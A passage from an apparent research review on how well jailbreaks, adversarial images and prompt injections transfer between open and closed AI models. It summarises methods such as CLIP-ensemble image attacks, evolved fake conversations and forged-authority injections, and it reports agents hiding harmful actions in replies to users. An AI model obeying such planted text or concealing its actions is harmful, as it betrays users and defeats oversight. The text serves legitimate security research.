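Open surrogates have done much better against closed multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. These models usually contain a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors for the language model. Many open multimodal models use a version of CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images to give a picture and its description similar vectors. Companies do not say which encoders their closed models use. But if those encoders respond to much the same features as CLIP, an attacker can optimise an image on CLIP alone, without running a language model.

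Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, introduced an attack of this kind called FOA-Attack (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model). It starts from a source image, such as a photograph of a street, and a target image, such as a photograph of a dog. It then adjusts the pixels of the source so that several CLIP encoders assign it nearly the same vectors as the target. With f for an encoder, x* for the altered image and x_t for the target image, the main part of the loss is

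1 − cos( f(x*), f(x_t) ),

which is zero when the two vectors point the same way. No pixel value may change by more than 16 on a scale of 255. That is less than the average distortion of 23 that Liu and colleagues needed in 2016 for attacks on ImageNet classifiers.

One vector for a whole image leaves out much of its detail, so FOA-Attack also compares the two images in parts. The encoder gives a vector to each small patch, and the attack groups the patches of each image into a few clusters. It then finds the way of matching one image's clusters to the other's that gives the smallest total distance, and adds that distance to the loss. It also gives more weight to encoders whose loss is falling slowly, so that the easiest surrogate does not dominate the result.

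Jia and colleagues used three CLIP encoders to build 1,000 such images and asked closed models to describe them. Each model also described the target image, and a judge model scored how similar the two descriptions were. A score above 0.5, meaning roughly that both descriptions had the same subject, counted as a success. The success rates were 75% on GPT-4o, 77% on GPT-4.1 and 53% on Gemini 2.0, but only 12% on Claude 3.5 and 16% on Claude 3.7. Being closed gave little protection in itself, since the rate on the small open model Gemma-3-12B was 35%, lower than on three of the closed models.

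The attack carried over the subject of the target image better than its details. In a test of 100 images with three keywords each, GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least one keyword for 92% of the images but all three for only 27%.

Newer models have not closed the gap. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, ran FOA-Attack again on later models and compared it with their own method, FRA-Attack. Both used three CLIP encoders, the same limit on pixel changes and 1,000 pairs of images. These are the success rates in per cent:

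| Attack | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack | 30.9 | 27.3 | 51.3 | 49.2 | 47.5 | 30.9 |
| FRA-Attack | 46.9 | 44.5 | 76.8 | 72.9 | 67.4 | 50.8 |

FRA-Attack is designed to separate what the surrogates share with other encoders from what is specific to them. It smooths the gradient before each step by damping its fine-grained components, because earlier work found most of the surrogate-specific noise there. When it matches parts of the two images, it uses only the components that vary quickly from patch to patch, since the overall vector already covers the rest. Each change added about six percentage points on GPT-5.4, but the attack did slightly better on Gemini 3 Flash without the smoothing.

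Between the two studies, Claude went from the hardest closed model to attack with FOA-Attack to the easiest, while OpenAI's models went from the easiest to among the hardest. A change of vision encoder could explain this, but the companies have not published enough to confirm it. Extended reasoning made almost no difference. Claude Opus 4.6 misdescribed 74% of the FRA-Attack images with reasoning on and 77% with it off. Yuan and colleagues argue that the attack corrupts what the model perceives before it begins to reason, so the model can reason only from corrupted evidence.

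Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) extend FOA-Attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their method optimises each image under simulated changes of exposure and colour temperature, and can leave parts that have no good counterpart out of the matching. They report that it outperforms earlier attacks on both open and closed models.

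### Adding more surrogates

These attacks depend heavily on using several surrogates. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the three encoders with one, FRA-Attack's success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. A single encoder can also work much better on one target than on another. In tests of an older attack by Jia and colleagues, a large CLIP encoder gave 42% success on GPT-4.1 and 1% on Claude 3.7, while a smaller one gave 6% on GPT-4.1 and 7% on Claude 3.7.

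Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, asked how far this can go. (They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues of 2016.) They varied the number of surrogates from 1 to 64, using ordinary image classifiers, and tested targeted attacks on classifiers outside the set. The success rate followed

success rate = α · log T + C,

where T is the number of surrogates, α depends on the target model, and C depends on the other conditions, such as the chosen label. Each doubling of the surrogates therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. If going from one surrogate to two adds five points, going from 32 to 64 also adds five, at the cost of 32 more models. The line cannot continue for ever, because a success rate stops at 100%.

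Simply averaging the gradients of many classifiers worked badly because the gradients pointed in such different directions that they largely cancelled out, and the optimiser stalled. Liu and colleagues got the steady gains only with optimisers that favour directions on which the surrogates agree. They also proved that an attack's excess loss on the target should shrink in proportion to 1/T. However, the proof relies on the assumption that Zheng and colleagues criticised, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own models do not meet it.

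Using 12 CLIP encoders as surrogates, Liu and colleagues report success rates above 90% on GPT-4o for three of five target objects, at the larger of two limits on pixel changes. They counted any description that mentioned the target object as a success. At that limit, GPT-4o mentioned a cat for 99% of the images but a car for only 52%. With half the permitted change, the rates were 58% and 22%. Claude 3.5 was only moderately harder to fool, with rates of 91% for the cat and 42% for the car at the larger limit. FOA-Attack achieved 12% on the same model, but it used three encoders and a stricter measure, so the two results are not directly comparable. They still suggest that Claude's apparent robustness to FOA-Attack was partly due to the small number of surrogates.

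As the number of surrogates grew, the added patterns also began to look like the chosen object to people. This supports the idea that larger ensembles find features many models share. It also makes the results less striking, because a model that reports a cat when a faint cat is visible has made only a small mistake. Liu and colleagues say that at the larger limit and above, the task starts to become drawing a new image. FOA-Attack and FRA-Attack both used that limit.

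An attacker who can send a few queries needs fewer surrogates. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports targeted attacks on image models. The attacks used 20 surrogates, adjusted each one's weight according to the target's outputs, and needed about three queries on average.

### Conversations evolved on an open model

The best recent evidence about harmful requests comes from attacks in ordinary language. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for invented conversations that lead up to a harmful request. The target receives the whole conversation as one input, including replies it never gave. An attacker model, Qwen3-8B, writes the conversations. A judge model scores each of the target's actual replies from 0 for a refusal to 5 for a guide a novice could follow, and the search uses high-scoring conversations as examples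 for the next attempts.

The researchers ran the search separately on four open models, with 50 harmful requests and up to 100 attempts at each. They counted a score of 4 or more, meaning nearly complete instructions, as a success. The search succeeded on every request for three of the models and on 90% for gpt-oss-120B, the larger of two open-weight models from OpenAI. They then replayed the successful conversations, unchanged, on the other three models. The table's rows show the model each conversation was developed on, and its columns show the model it was replayed on, with success rates in per cent.

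| Developed on | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20B | Llama 3.1-70B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 16 | 64 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82 | – | 70 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 92 | 8 | – | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70 | 72 | 46 | – |

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that attacks developed on stronger models tend to work on weaker ones and rarely the reverse. Size alone does not explain the pattern, since conversations developed on the 70-billion-parameter model almost always failed on the 20-billion one. Family seems to matter too, because the conversations that worked best by far on each of the two gpt-oss models were developed on the other. The experiment included only one pair of models from the same family, so it cannot separate the effect of family from that of strength.

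To test closed models, the researchers replayed 40 unaltered conversations that had earned the top score on gpt-oss-120B. GPT-4o-mini gave complete or nearly complete harmful instructions in 90% of cases, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash in 70%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 17.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 15%. Opus flatly refused 26 of the 40 and Sonnet 25, whereas none of the other three models refused more than four. Counting only responses that earned the top score, the rates were much lower, at 17.5% for GPT-5 and 22.5% for Gemini 3 Flash.

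A success rate of 70% on GPT-5 is far above anything suffixes have achieved on recent closed models, but it is weaker evidence for using *small* surrogates than it seems, because the surrogate had 120 billion parameters. Conversations developed on the 8-billion-parameter model worked on gpt-oss-120B only 2% of the time, and nobody replayed them on the closed models. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5, so the clearest evidence of transfer between developers is the 70% success rate on Gemini.

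Two features of the design may also inflate the rates. First, gpt-oss-120B was both surrogate and judge, and no human checked its scores, so the search could have favoured conversations whose replies it overrates. Second, the search rewrites the final request as well as the conversation before it. gpt-oss-120B had refused every request in its original wording, but the rewritten request alone succeeded 48% of the time. Without a similar comparison on GPT-5 and Gemini, it is unclear how much of their compliance came from the conversation and how much from a milder request. The large difference between Claude and the others is harder to attribute to the judge, because all five models were given the same conversations and scored the same way.

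### Misreading an image is not obeying a request

The obvious objection to the image results is that causing a perception error is different from jailbreaking a model. An attack that makes a model call a street a dog doesn't have to overcome safety training, but a jailbreak does. The image attack only has to fool the vision encoder, and encoders from different developers may have learned similar features from similar pictures. Whether a language model complies with a harmful request depends on later training, which differs more between companies.

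Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribed 73% of the FRA-Attack images but gave harmful instructions in only 15% of the replayed conversations. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 misdescribed fewer than half of the images, while the related GPT-5 complied in 70% of the conversations. Resistance to one kind of attack therefore doesn't reliably predict resistance to the other. Images optimised to make models comply with harmful requests have mostly failed to transfer.

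Defenders of open surrogates can reply that some attackers only need a model to misread an image. If a program approves a product photo or acts on a screenshot based on a model's interpretation of it, the attacker has no refusal to overcome. That is a reasonable inference from the results, but FOA-Attack, FRA-Attack and the 12-encoder attack all measured success by how models described images, and none of them tested a closed model that had to act on its interpretation.

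## The case that transfer rarely crosses model families

Some researchers argue that an optimised attack is fitted to its surrogate and closely related models, and loses most of its effectiveness on other models. After adversarial suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, many people had expected an attack found on one language model to work on most others.

### Suffixes on thirteen open models

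Nine months after Zou and colleagues published their suffixes, Meade, Patel and Reddy tested the method on 13 open chat models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024). Developers had trained six of these models for safety by preference optimisation, which uses many pairs of answers to steer a model towards the better answer in each pair. The six were two sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Gemma and two versions of Starling. The other seven, including Vicuna and Guanaco, had no such safety training.

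Meade and colleagues measured a suffix's effect as the share of requests a model answered harmfully with the suffix attached, minus the share it answered harmfully without it. They optimised three suffixes on each of three sets of surrogate models that Zou and colleagues had used. Some of the suffixes worked on Guanaco-7B and on MPT-7B, a model from another developer. On Llama 2-7B, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling, the average increase in harmful answers was zero. Unfamiliar requests can't explain these failures, because the suffixes were tested on the same 25 requests they were optimised on. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, counting any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but found little transfer to GPT-4.

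Meade and colleagues next used the six preference-optimised models as surrogates, singly and in pairs. None of these suffixes transferred to a Llama 2 model, not even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. But many of the suffixes barely worked on their own surrogates, so they do not test whether working attacks transfer. Those optimised on Llama 2-13B raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of 4 percentage points, and two of the three optimised on both Llama 2 models produced no harmful answers from either. Meade and colleagues stopped each run after 24 hours at most, and they say that transferable suffixes may exist but that GCG does not find them reliably.

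Their most informative experiment compared the chat version of Llama 2-7B with a copy made by fine-tuning the base version, which has no safety training, on the chat version's replies. Averaged over five test sets, the copy gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests without an attack suffix, and the original gave none. Yet GCG broke the copy within the first few steps, while the original remained slow and hard to break, so learning to refuse had not made the copy resistant to attack. Other models trained on example answers were also easier to break, and suffixes optimized on other models transferred to several of them.

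These results refute the claim of universal transfer, but they only partly support the view that transfer rarely crosses model families. Suffixes transferred from Vicuna to MPT-7B but failed to transfer between two sizes of Llama 2, so the target's safety training predicted success better than its family did. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that suffixes transferred more easily from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the less safety-trained of the two, than in the other direction.

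### From Qwen3-4B to seven other models

For their transfer test, Hofer and colleagues chose 20 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and kept only cases in which an injection had succeeded at least some of the time on Qwen3-4B. They replayed each injection unchanged six times on each of seven other models. They tested single-task injections, each optimised for one known user task, and universal injections, which are designed for an attacker who does not know what the user will ask. A universal injection uses one set of tokens optimised over 18 pairs of tasks and goals. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

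| Model | Single-task injections | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (surrogate) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking variant | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |

Qwen3-235B has almost 60 times as many parameters as the surrogate, yet single-task injections kept 40% of their original success rate on it and universal ones kept 62%. On three of the four closed models, the injections lost almost all of their effectiveness. Hofer and colleagues therefore consider architecture and training a bigger barrier to transfer than size. The universal injections were weaker than the single-task ones on the surrogate but did better on every larger Qwen model and on Gemini. Optimizing an injection for many tasks at once probably makes it less dependent on the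 quirks of a single prompt, which may also make it less dependent on a single model.

However, the experiment's only targets from other families were closed commercial models, which may resist attacks from any source. When Hofer and colleagues ran TAP, the black-box search, directly against GPT-5, its single-task injections succeeded in only 4.5% of attempts and its universal ones in 4.7%. GPT-5 often responded by asking the user for more details, which defeats an attack that needs the agent to act immediately. A transfer rate below 2% therefore reflects GPT-5's general resistance as well as any mismatch with Qwen. A small, weakly defended model from another developer would have been a better test of whether transfer rarely crosses families.

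The rates within the Qwen family may also overstate what the optimised tokens contributed. On Qwen3-4B, the attacker's plain-English instruction alone succeeded about 25% of the time in the team chat tasks and 20% in the banking tasks, though almost never in office work or travel booking. The success rates for the larger Qwen models include any attacks that would have succeeded with the instruction alone.

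### How weak an optimiser GCG is

GCG may also have produced injections that were too weak to transfer to another model. On the office and team chat tasks, Hofer and colleagues' variant with random swaps succeeded in about 33% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 25% for standard GCG. They suggest that the loss is too irregular for the gradient to guide the search well.

TAP also beat GCG on the full set of 80 task pairs, even though it used only the model's replies. On Qwen3-4B, its universal injections succeeded in 45.2% of attempts, compared with 24.1% for GCG, and its single-task injections in 44.6%, compared with 23.0%. TAP also took fewer hours, roughly 0.6 for a single-task run compared with 1.5 for GCG, and 2.4 for a universal run compared with 21.9. These results depended on using GPT-5 to write the attacks. When GPT-5-mini wrote them, TAP's universal injections succeeded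 only 10.7% of the time, less than half as often as GCG's.

If GCG gets an injection only just past the surrogate's defences, a slightly different model may resist it. Image attacks behaved this way when the distortion was small. Hofer and colleagues used one surrogate, and acknowledge that optimising on several at once might improve transfer between families. They also did not run more advanced white-box methods, such as Checkpoint-GCG.

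A weak surrogate causes another problem that better optimisation would not fix. TAP often succeeded against Qwen3-4B on its first attempt with a forged order that claimed special authority. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders, and the injections that worked on it looked like ordinary content, such as a bill with payment instructions. A search that stops at the first injection that works on the surrogate will often end before it finds these subtler ones.

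### Images that jailbreak one model and no other

Image jailbreaks test whether poor optimisation explains why attacks fail to transfer, because pixels are much easier to optimise than tokens. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open vision-language models in which a small connecting network translates a vision encoder's output into input for a language model. The researchers optimised images to make a model give harmful answers to many different requests, and Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

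An image optimised on any one of 30 vision-language models jailbroke that model within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on the others, even those that shared its vision encoder or language model. Optimising on several models at once did not improve transfer. When the researchers optimised images on three sets of eight models, each image jailbroke all eight models in its set and none outside it.

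Weak optimisation can't explain these failures. Strong defences can't either, because some of the targets used language models with no safety training. The failures are also more severe than the family view predicts, because they occurred even between models with the same encoder and language model, which are more closely related than two sizes of Qwen.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for models similar enough for an attack image to transfer between them. They found partial transfer between models that started from identical weights and trained on overlapping data. On three such targets, the score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the surrogate. Images also transferred to later versions of the same model, but the effect faded as training continued. An image built after the first pass through the training data gave a score of about 40% after the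 third pass, not far above the 30% without an attack.

When Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images on eight models that were all very similar to the target, the images worked almost as well on the target as on those eight. The one exception was a target whose connecting network was first trained separately while the language model stayed fixed. No image transferred to it, although it had started from the same weights as the others. They infer that the way a model passes visual information to its language model is critical. This may help explain why these images fail in cases where CLIP-based attacks succeed, since those attacks only have to fool the encoder.

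Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. A 20-token suffix has roughly 10^100 possible values, while the number of possible 512 by 512 pixel images has about 1.9 million digits. With that many options, an optimiser can find an image that works on all eight surrogates without finding any weakness they share with a ninth model. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce this freedom by randomly transforming the image during optimisation and penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Gupta and colleagues have proposed a different explanation, with a proof, based on what two models' internal representations share.

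*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) reports the same failure in a different design. Meta's Chameleon converts images into tokens and processes them together with text tokens, without a separate connecting network. Gradients cannot pass through that conversion, so the researchers trained a small network to bypass it during optimisation. Their best images made Chameleon-7B comply with 72.5% of harmful requests that had not been used in the optimisation. On Chameleon-30B, every image scored 0%. On LLaVA-1.6, a vision-language model with a different architecture, the images reached 10%, against 8.8% with no attack.

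One of the researchers' two types of image was unlikely to transfer, because it stopped working even on Chameleon-7B when they removed the bypass and the model converted the image normally. The other type still succeeded on 47.5% of requests under normal conversion, so its failure on the other two models is better evidence against transfer.

Rando and colleagues also optimised GCG suffixes on Chameleon-7B and, contrary to the family view, these transferred better to LLaVA-1.6 than to a larger Chameleon. The best suffix worked on 50% of requests to Chameleon-7B and 41.3% of requests to LLaVA-1.6, but only 6.3% of requests to Chameleon-30B. Chameleon-30B refused 98.8% of the harmful requests before any attack, so its high refusal rate seems to have mattered more than its being in the same family as the surrogate. The result is noisy, since the best suffix was optimised on 10 requests, but one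 optimised on 20 worked on only 7.5% of requests to LLaVA-1.6. LLaVA-1.6 is also somewhat related to Chameleon, because the version they tested was built around Llama 3, another Meta model.

### Better suffixes, and attacks people can read

If transfer fails only because the suffixes are weak, a stronger optimiser should fix it. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes a method that outperforms GCG on both the surrogate and closed models. It helped most on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where a suffix found on Vicuna-7B succeeded on 82% of requests, but that model was already known to be vulnerable to Vicuna suffixes. Success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were higher than GCG's but still low.

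Optimising an attack further can even make it less general. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a test of 15 GCG suffixes on requests other than the ones used to make them. Suffixes with a high final loss, which would normally count as failures, worked on 71.3% of the new requests, compared with 46.3% for those with a low loss. This is transfer between prompts rather than between models, but it suggests that GCG can overfit as it continues. Zou and colleagues similarly saw success on closed models fall in the second half of a run.

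The sharpest comparison comes from *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studies direct prompt injection, with tasks such as making a model reveal a key it was told to keep secret. The method starts from readable prompts that combine pieces people wrote for a prompt injection game, then revises them using the internal activations of a surrogate model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table compares success rates, in per cent, for the starting prompts, the revised prompts and GCG suffixes optimised on the same surrogate.

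| Model | Starting prompts | Activation-guided prompts | GCG suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (surrogate) | 58.0 | 71.6 | 58.69 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.6 | 64.8 | 20.66 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.4 | 44.0 | 6.66 |
| Llama 3-8B | 37.0 | 44.4 | 5.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.2 | 23.2 | 0.66 |

On Llama 3, the activation-guided prompts kept a success rate of 44.4%, while GCG fell to 5.55%. GCG had done well on the surrogate, so a failed search can't explain the drop. Most of the activation-guided prompts' transfer came from the human-written wording they started with, although Li and colleagues had chosen some of that wording because it worked on Qwen2.5-7B. The starting prompts already succeeded 37.0% of the time on Llama 3, and revising them added nothing on GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1. The revisions helped more on two tasks the method had not trained on, where they raised success by 12 to 24 percentage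 points on all five models.

The starting prompts also show how easy each target is to fool, which Hofer and colleagues' experiment did not measure. The two Llama models obeyed 37% to 44% of these prompts, so neither was well defended, yet GCG suffixes from Qwen2.5-7B almost never worked on either. On Qwen2-7B, which was about as easy to fool as the surrogate, GCG kept roughly a third of its success. For GCG suffixes built on one model, then, family matters even when the target is weak, though the change of version within the Qwen family was also enough to stop most of them.

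The same does not hold for readable attacks in general. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' conversations usually still worked when moved from gpt-oss-120B to Gemini 3 Flash, but Hofer and colleagues cite 95 human-written injections from the Gray Swan competition that worked on a Qwen model and failed on every closed model. Both sets of attacks were readable and moved from one developer's model to another's, so neither the optimiser nor the change of family explains why only one set succeeded.

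## The case that attacks pass from robust models to weaker ones

Dziemian and colleagues had 276 injections in their replay set that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, and they published the 95 that failed on every closed model. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) explains that Gray Swan chose these 95 because their failure to transfer made them safe to publish. The AI companies received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and the British and American government institutes received everything. The public set is therefore weak evidence about model families, because anyone who tests transfer with it is using attacks already filtered for not transferring.

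The full set is the main evidence for the robustness view, which holds that the direction of transfer matters most. A model is "robust" here if attacks on it rarely succeed, whatever its size. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifiers showed a similar asymmetry, as did the suffixes that transferred more easily from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2.

### Forty-four attacks on Claude Opus 4.5

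Entrants in the competition made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. In one scenario, an agent checks a mailbox for urgent messages, and the planted text has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Entrants could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause, so they had an easier task than most real attackers.

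Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and Opus in about 2%. After a harmful action, Opus's reply to the user met the judge's criteria for hiding it 24% of the time, compared with 53% for Gemini. General ability does not explain the ranking well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks on Kimi succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

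Dziemian and colleagues replayed up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of a model and a scenario. Only 44 of these came from Opus, against which roughly 60 of 12,000 attempts had succeeded. The table shows the percentage of replayed attacks that succeeded.

| Attacks that had beaten | Replayed on Claude Opus 4.5 | Replayed on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50 or more | 44–81 |
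| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10 | up to 69 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5 | over 10 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0 | 1 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64 on weaker models |

The first row comes close to testing the robustness view against the family view. Every target except Sonnet and Haiku came from a different developer than Opus, and at least 44% of the attacks worked on each. The last row also counts against a strict family view, since 25% to 64% of Qwen's attacks worked on each of several weaker models, all from other developers. But people wrote these attacks in readable text, so neither row shows that a GCG suffix would transfer as well.

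The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a partner in the analysis, reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks on robust models were likely to transfer to weaker ones, "but not the other way around".

Forty-four attacks are a small sample. Even if they were independent, a rate of 44% would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

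### A threshold for each model

A very simple account predicts much of this pattern without the appeal to safety training that Dziemian and colleagues make. Suppose that every attack has a strength, every model has a threshold, and an attack succeeds exactly when its strength exceeds the threshold. The attacks that beat a robust model are then a subset of those that beat a weaker one, so all of them transfer downwards. In the other direction, the transfer rate is

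P(robust model falls | weak model falls) = p_R / p_W,

where p_R and p_W are the shares of all attacks that beat the robust and the weak model. With 0.5% for Opus and 8.5% for Gemini, the result is about 6%. The calculation assumes that people tried the same attacks on both models.

Some asymmetry would appear even if the two models had no weakness in common. If J is the share of attacks that beat both models, and p_R and p_W are the shares that beat the robust and the weak model, then the transfer rate is J / p_R from robust to weak and J / p_W from weak to robust. The first rate is always larger, by a factor of p_W / p_R. If success on Opus and success on Gemini were independent, 8.5% of the attacks that work on Opus would work on Gemini, and 0.5% of the attacks that work on Gemini would work on Opus. The asymmetry alone is therefore not evidence about how attacks work. The informative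 quantity is J, or equivalently how far a transfer rate exceeds the target's ordinary success rate.

Measuring J properly requires running the same attacks on every model. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. They gave agents 18 everyday tasks, such as looking up an event in a calendar, on copies of six websites. For each task they wrote 35 injections, one for every combination of seven principles of persuasion and five known ways of manipulating language models. An injection succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. They ran all 630 injections on all six models.

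GPT-5 was the hardest model to mislead, with 80 successful attacks. The table compares it with the other models, in per cent. The last column shows how often the attacks that succeeded on each model would also work on GPT-5 if a single threshold explained all the results. It is calculated from the number of successes on each model.

| Model | Success rate of all injections | GPT-5's attacks that worked on it | Its attacks that worked on GPT-5 | Threshold prediction for the previous column |
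|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 | 73.8 | 56.7 | 76.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20 | 90.0 | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 27 | 81.2 | 38.0 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 78.8 | 32.8 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43 | 88.8 | 26.0 | 29.3 |

The threshold account fits fairly well. Attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 transferred 82.5% of the time on average. The account predicts 100%, and the rate would be 27% if success on one model were unrelated to success on another. Sharing a developer made little difference, since the attacks worked about as often on Google's Gemini as on gpt-oss-120B, which is an OpenAI model like GPT-5.

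Korgul and colleagues say that attacks that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1 transferred poorly, at 39.1% on average, but that is low only compared with the rate for attacks that succeeded on GPT-5. The average injection worked on the same five targets about 21% of the time, so attacks that had worked on DeepSeek-R1 were nearly twice as likely to work on those targets. On GPT-5 alone, the success rate doubled from 13% to 26%. Success on the weaker model therefore helps predict success on the more robust one, although most of these attacks still fail on GPT-5 because it resists most injections.

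Llama 4 Maverick complicates the idea that robustness makes a model a good source of transferable attacks. Attacks on it had the second-lowest success rate, but it also completed only 22% of ordinary tasks without an attack, compared with 89% for GPT-5. The low attack success rate is probably due more to Llama being poor at completing tasks than to good defences. Even so, attacks that succeeded against Llama transferred 70% of the time on average, slightly more than those that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7. Attacks that succeed where few others do seem to transfer well, regardless of why the others failed.

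In TRAP, an attack's success also depends partly on where the attacker puts it. Buttons accounted for 77 of the 80 successes on GPT-5, although Korgul and colleagues alternated buttons with links. If half of the injections were buttons, then a button worked on DeepSeek-R1 about 61% of the time. That makes the right baseline for the attacks that worked on GPT-5 nearer 60% than 43%, but their 88.8% success rate on DeepSeek is still well above it. In a separate test on three open models, injections worked 52% of the time in the "About" section of a profile and 4% of the time in a random post. Some of the overlap between models may just reflect which text an agent has to read to do its task.

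### Where one threshold is not enough

Fewer of the competition's attacks transferred to Opus than the single-threshold account predicts. The success rate was 0.5% on Opus and no higher than 8.5% on any model, so at least 6% of the 276 attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, or about 16, should also have worked on Opus. The observed rate was 0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a sharper test because its success rate, 1.3%, was closer to that of Opus. The account predicts that 38% of the attacks that worked on Haiku would also work on Opus, but at most 10% did.

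One possible reason is that attacks do not work every time. Dziemian and colleagues replayed each attack once on each model, and many failed even on the model they had originally beaten. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models still worked again at least half the time. The successes on Opus were therefore not random slips, because a slip with a 0.5% chance would almost never recur. Since repeats often fail, 100% was not a realistic prediction for downward transfer. Attacks that had beaten Opus worked on other models about as often as attacks typically worked when repeated on the model they had originally beaten. But unreliable repeats cannot explain the upward failures, because halving the predictions would still leave expected success rates of 3% for attacks that had beaten Qwen and 19% for those that had beaten Haiku.

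Differences between scenarios explain more. Entrants beat Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios of the main rounds, while Qwen's 276 attacks, at no more than nine per scenario, must come from at least 31. Many of these attacks therefore demanded actions that nobody got Opus to take. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports older results from a Gray Swan benchmark, in which strong injections succeeded on that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The actual rate is far lower, presumably because in some scenarios almost every attack fails. The threshold account can accommodate this by giving each model a separate threshold in each scenario, but it then predicts much less.

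The success of some kinds of attack also depends on the model. Fake reasoning, written to look like the agent's own, was among the most successful strategies on every group of models in the competition. But text that imitates the markers separating parts of a conversation worked especially well on the GPT and Claude models, while the open-weight models were more susceptible to strategies that ranked lower overall. In TRAP, the attacks that worked most often on GPT-5 claimed that other users had already complied or appealed to consistency, and those that worked most often on DeepSeek-R1 claimed authority. If each model has its own weak points, a single number can't describe how strong an attack is.

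Model family may matter as well as robustness. Sonnet was the only model besides Opus whose attacks worked on Opus more than 10% of the time, and Anthropic makes both. But Anthropic also makes Haiku, whose attacks did not reach that level, so a shared developer was not enough. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found a similar mix of family and strength effects in their replayed conversations.

A direct way to test the threshold idea is to change a target's defences while keeping the model and the attacks the same. *CounterSteer* (2026), a paper on protecting agents, includes such an experiment, using a scenario with two written warnings against following instructions found in e-mails. Replayed attacks, which had been written for other models, worked 7.0% of the time with both warnings in place and 25.4% of the time without them. Either warning alone kept the rate close to 7.0%. A good part of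 the apparent failure to transfer was therefore due to the target's defences.

### How the entrants worked

A competition is a poor way to measure the direction of transfer, because entrants choose which attacks to try on which models. They could write an attack on an easy model, see it work and then try it on harder ones. Any attack that succeeded on Opus this way had already worked on a weaker model, so its downward transfer existed before the replay began. The organisers shuffled the models' false names for each entrant, but after a few dozen attempts an entrant could presumably tell which models were easy.

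Reuse would also distort the threshold prediction. If people tried only their best attacks on Opus, its 0.5% success rate overstates how well an average attack would have done against it. The true ratio of success rates would then be smaller than the one used in the calculation, which would lower the predicted upward transfer. That could account for some of the gap between 6% and 0%.

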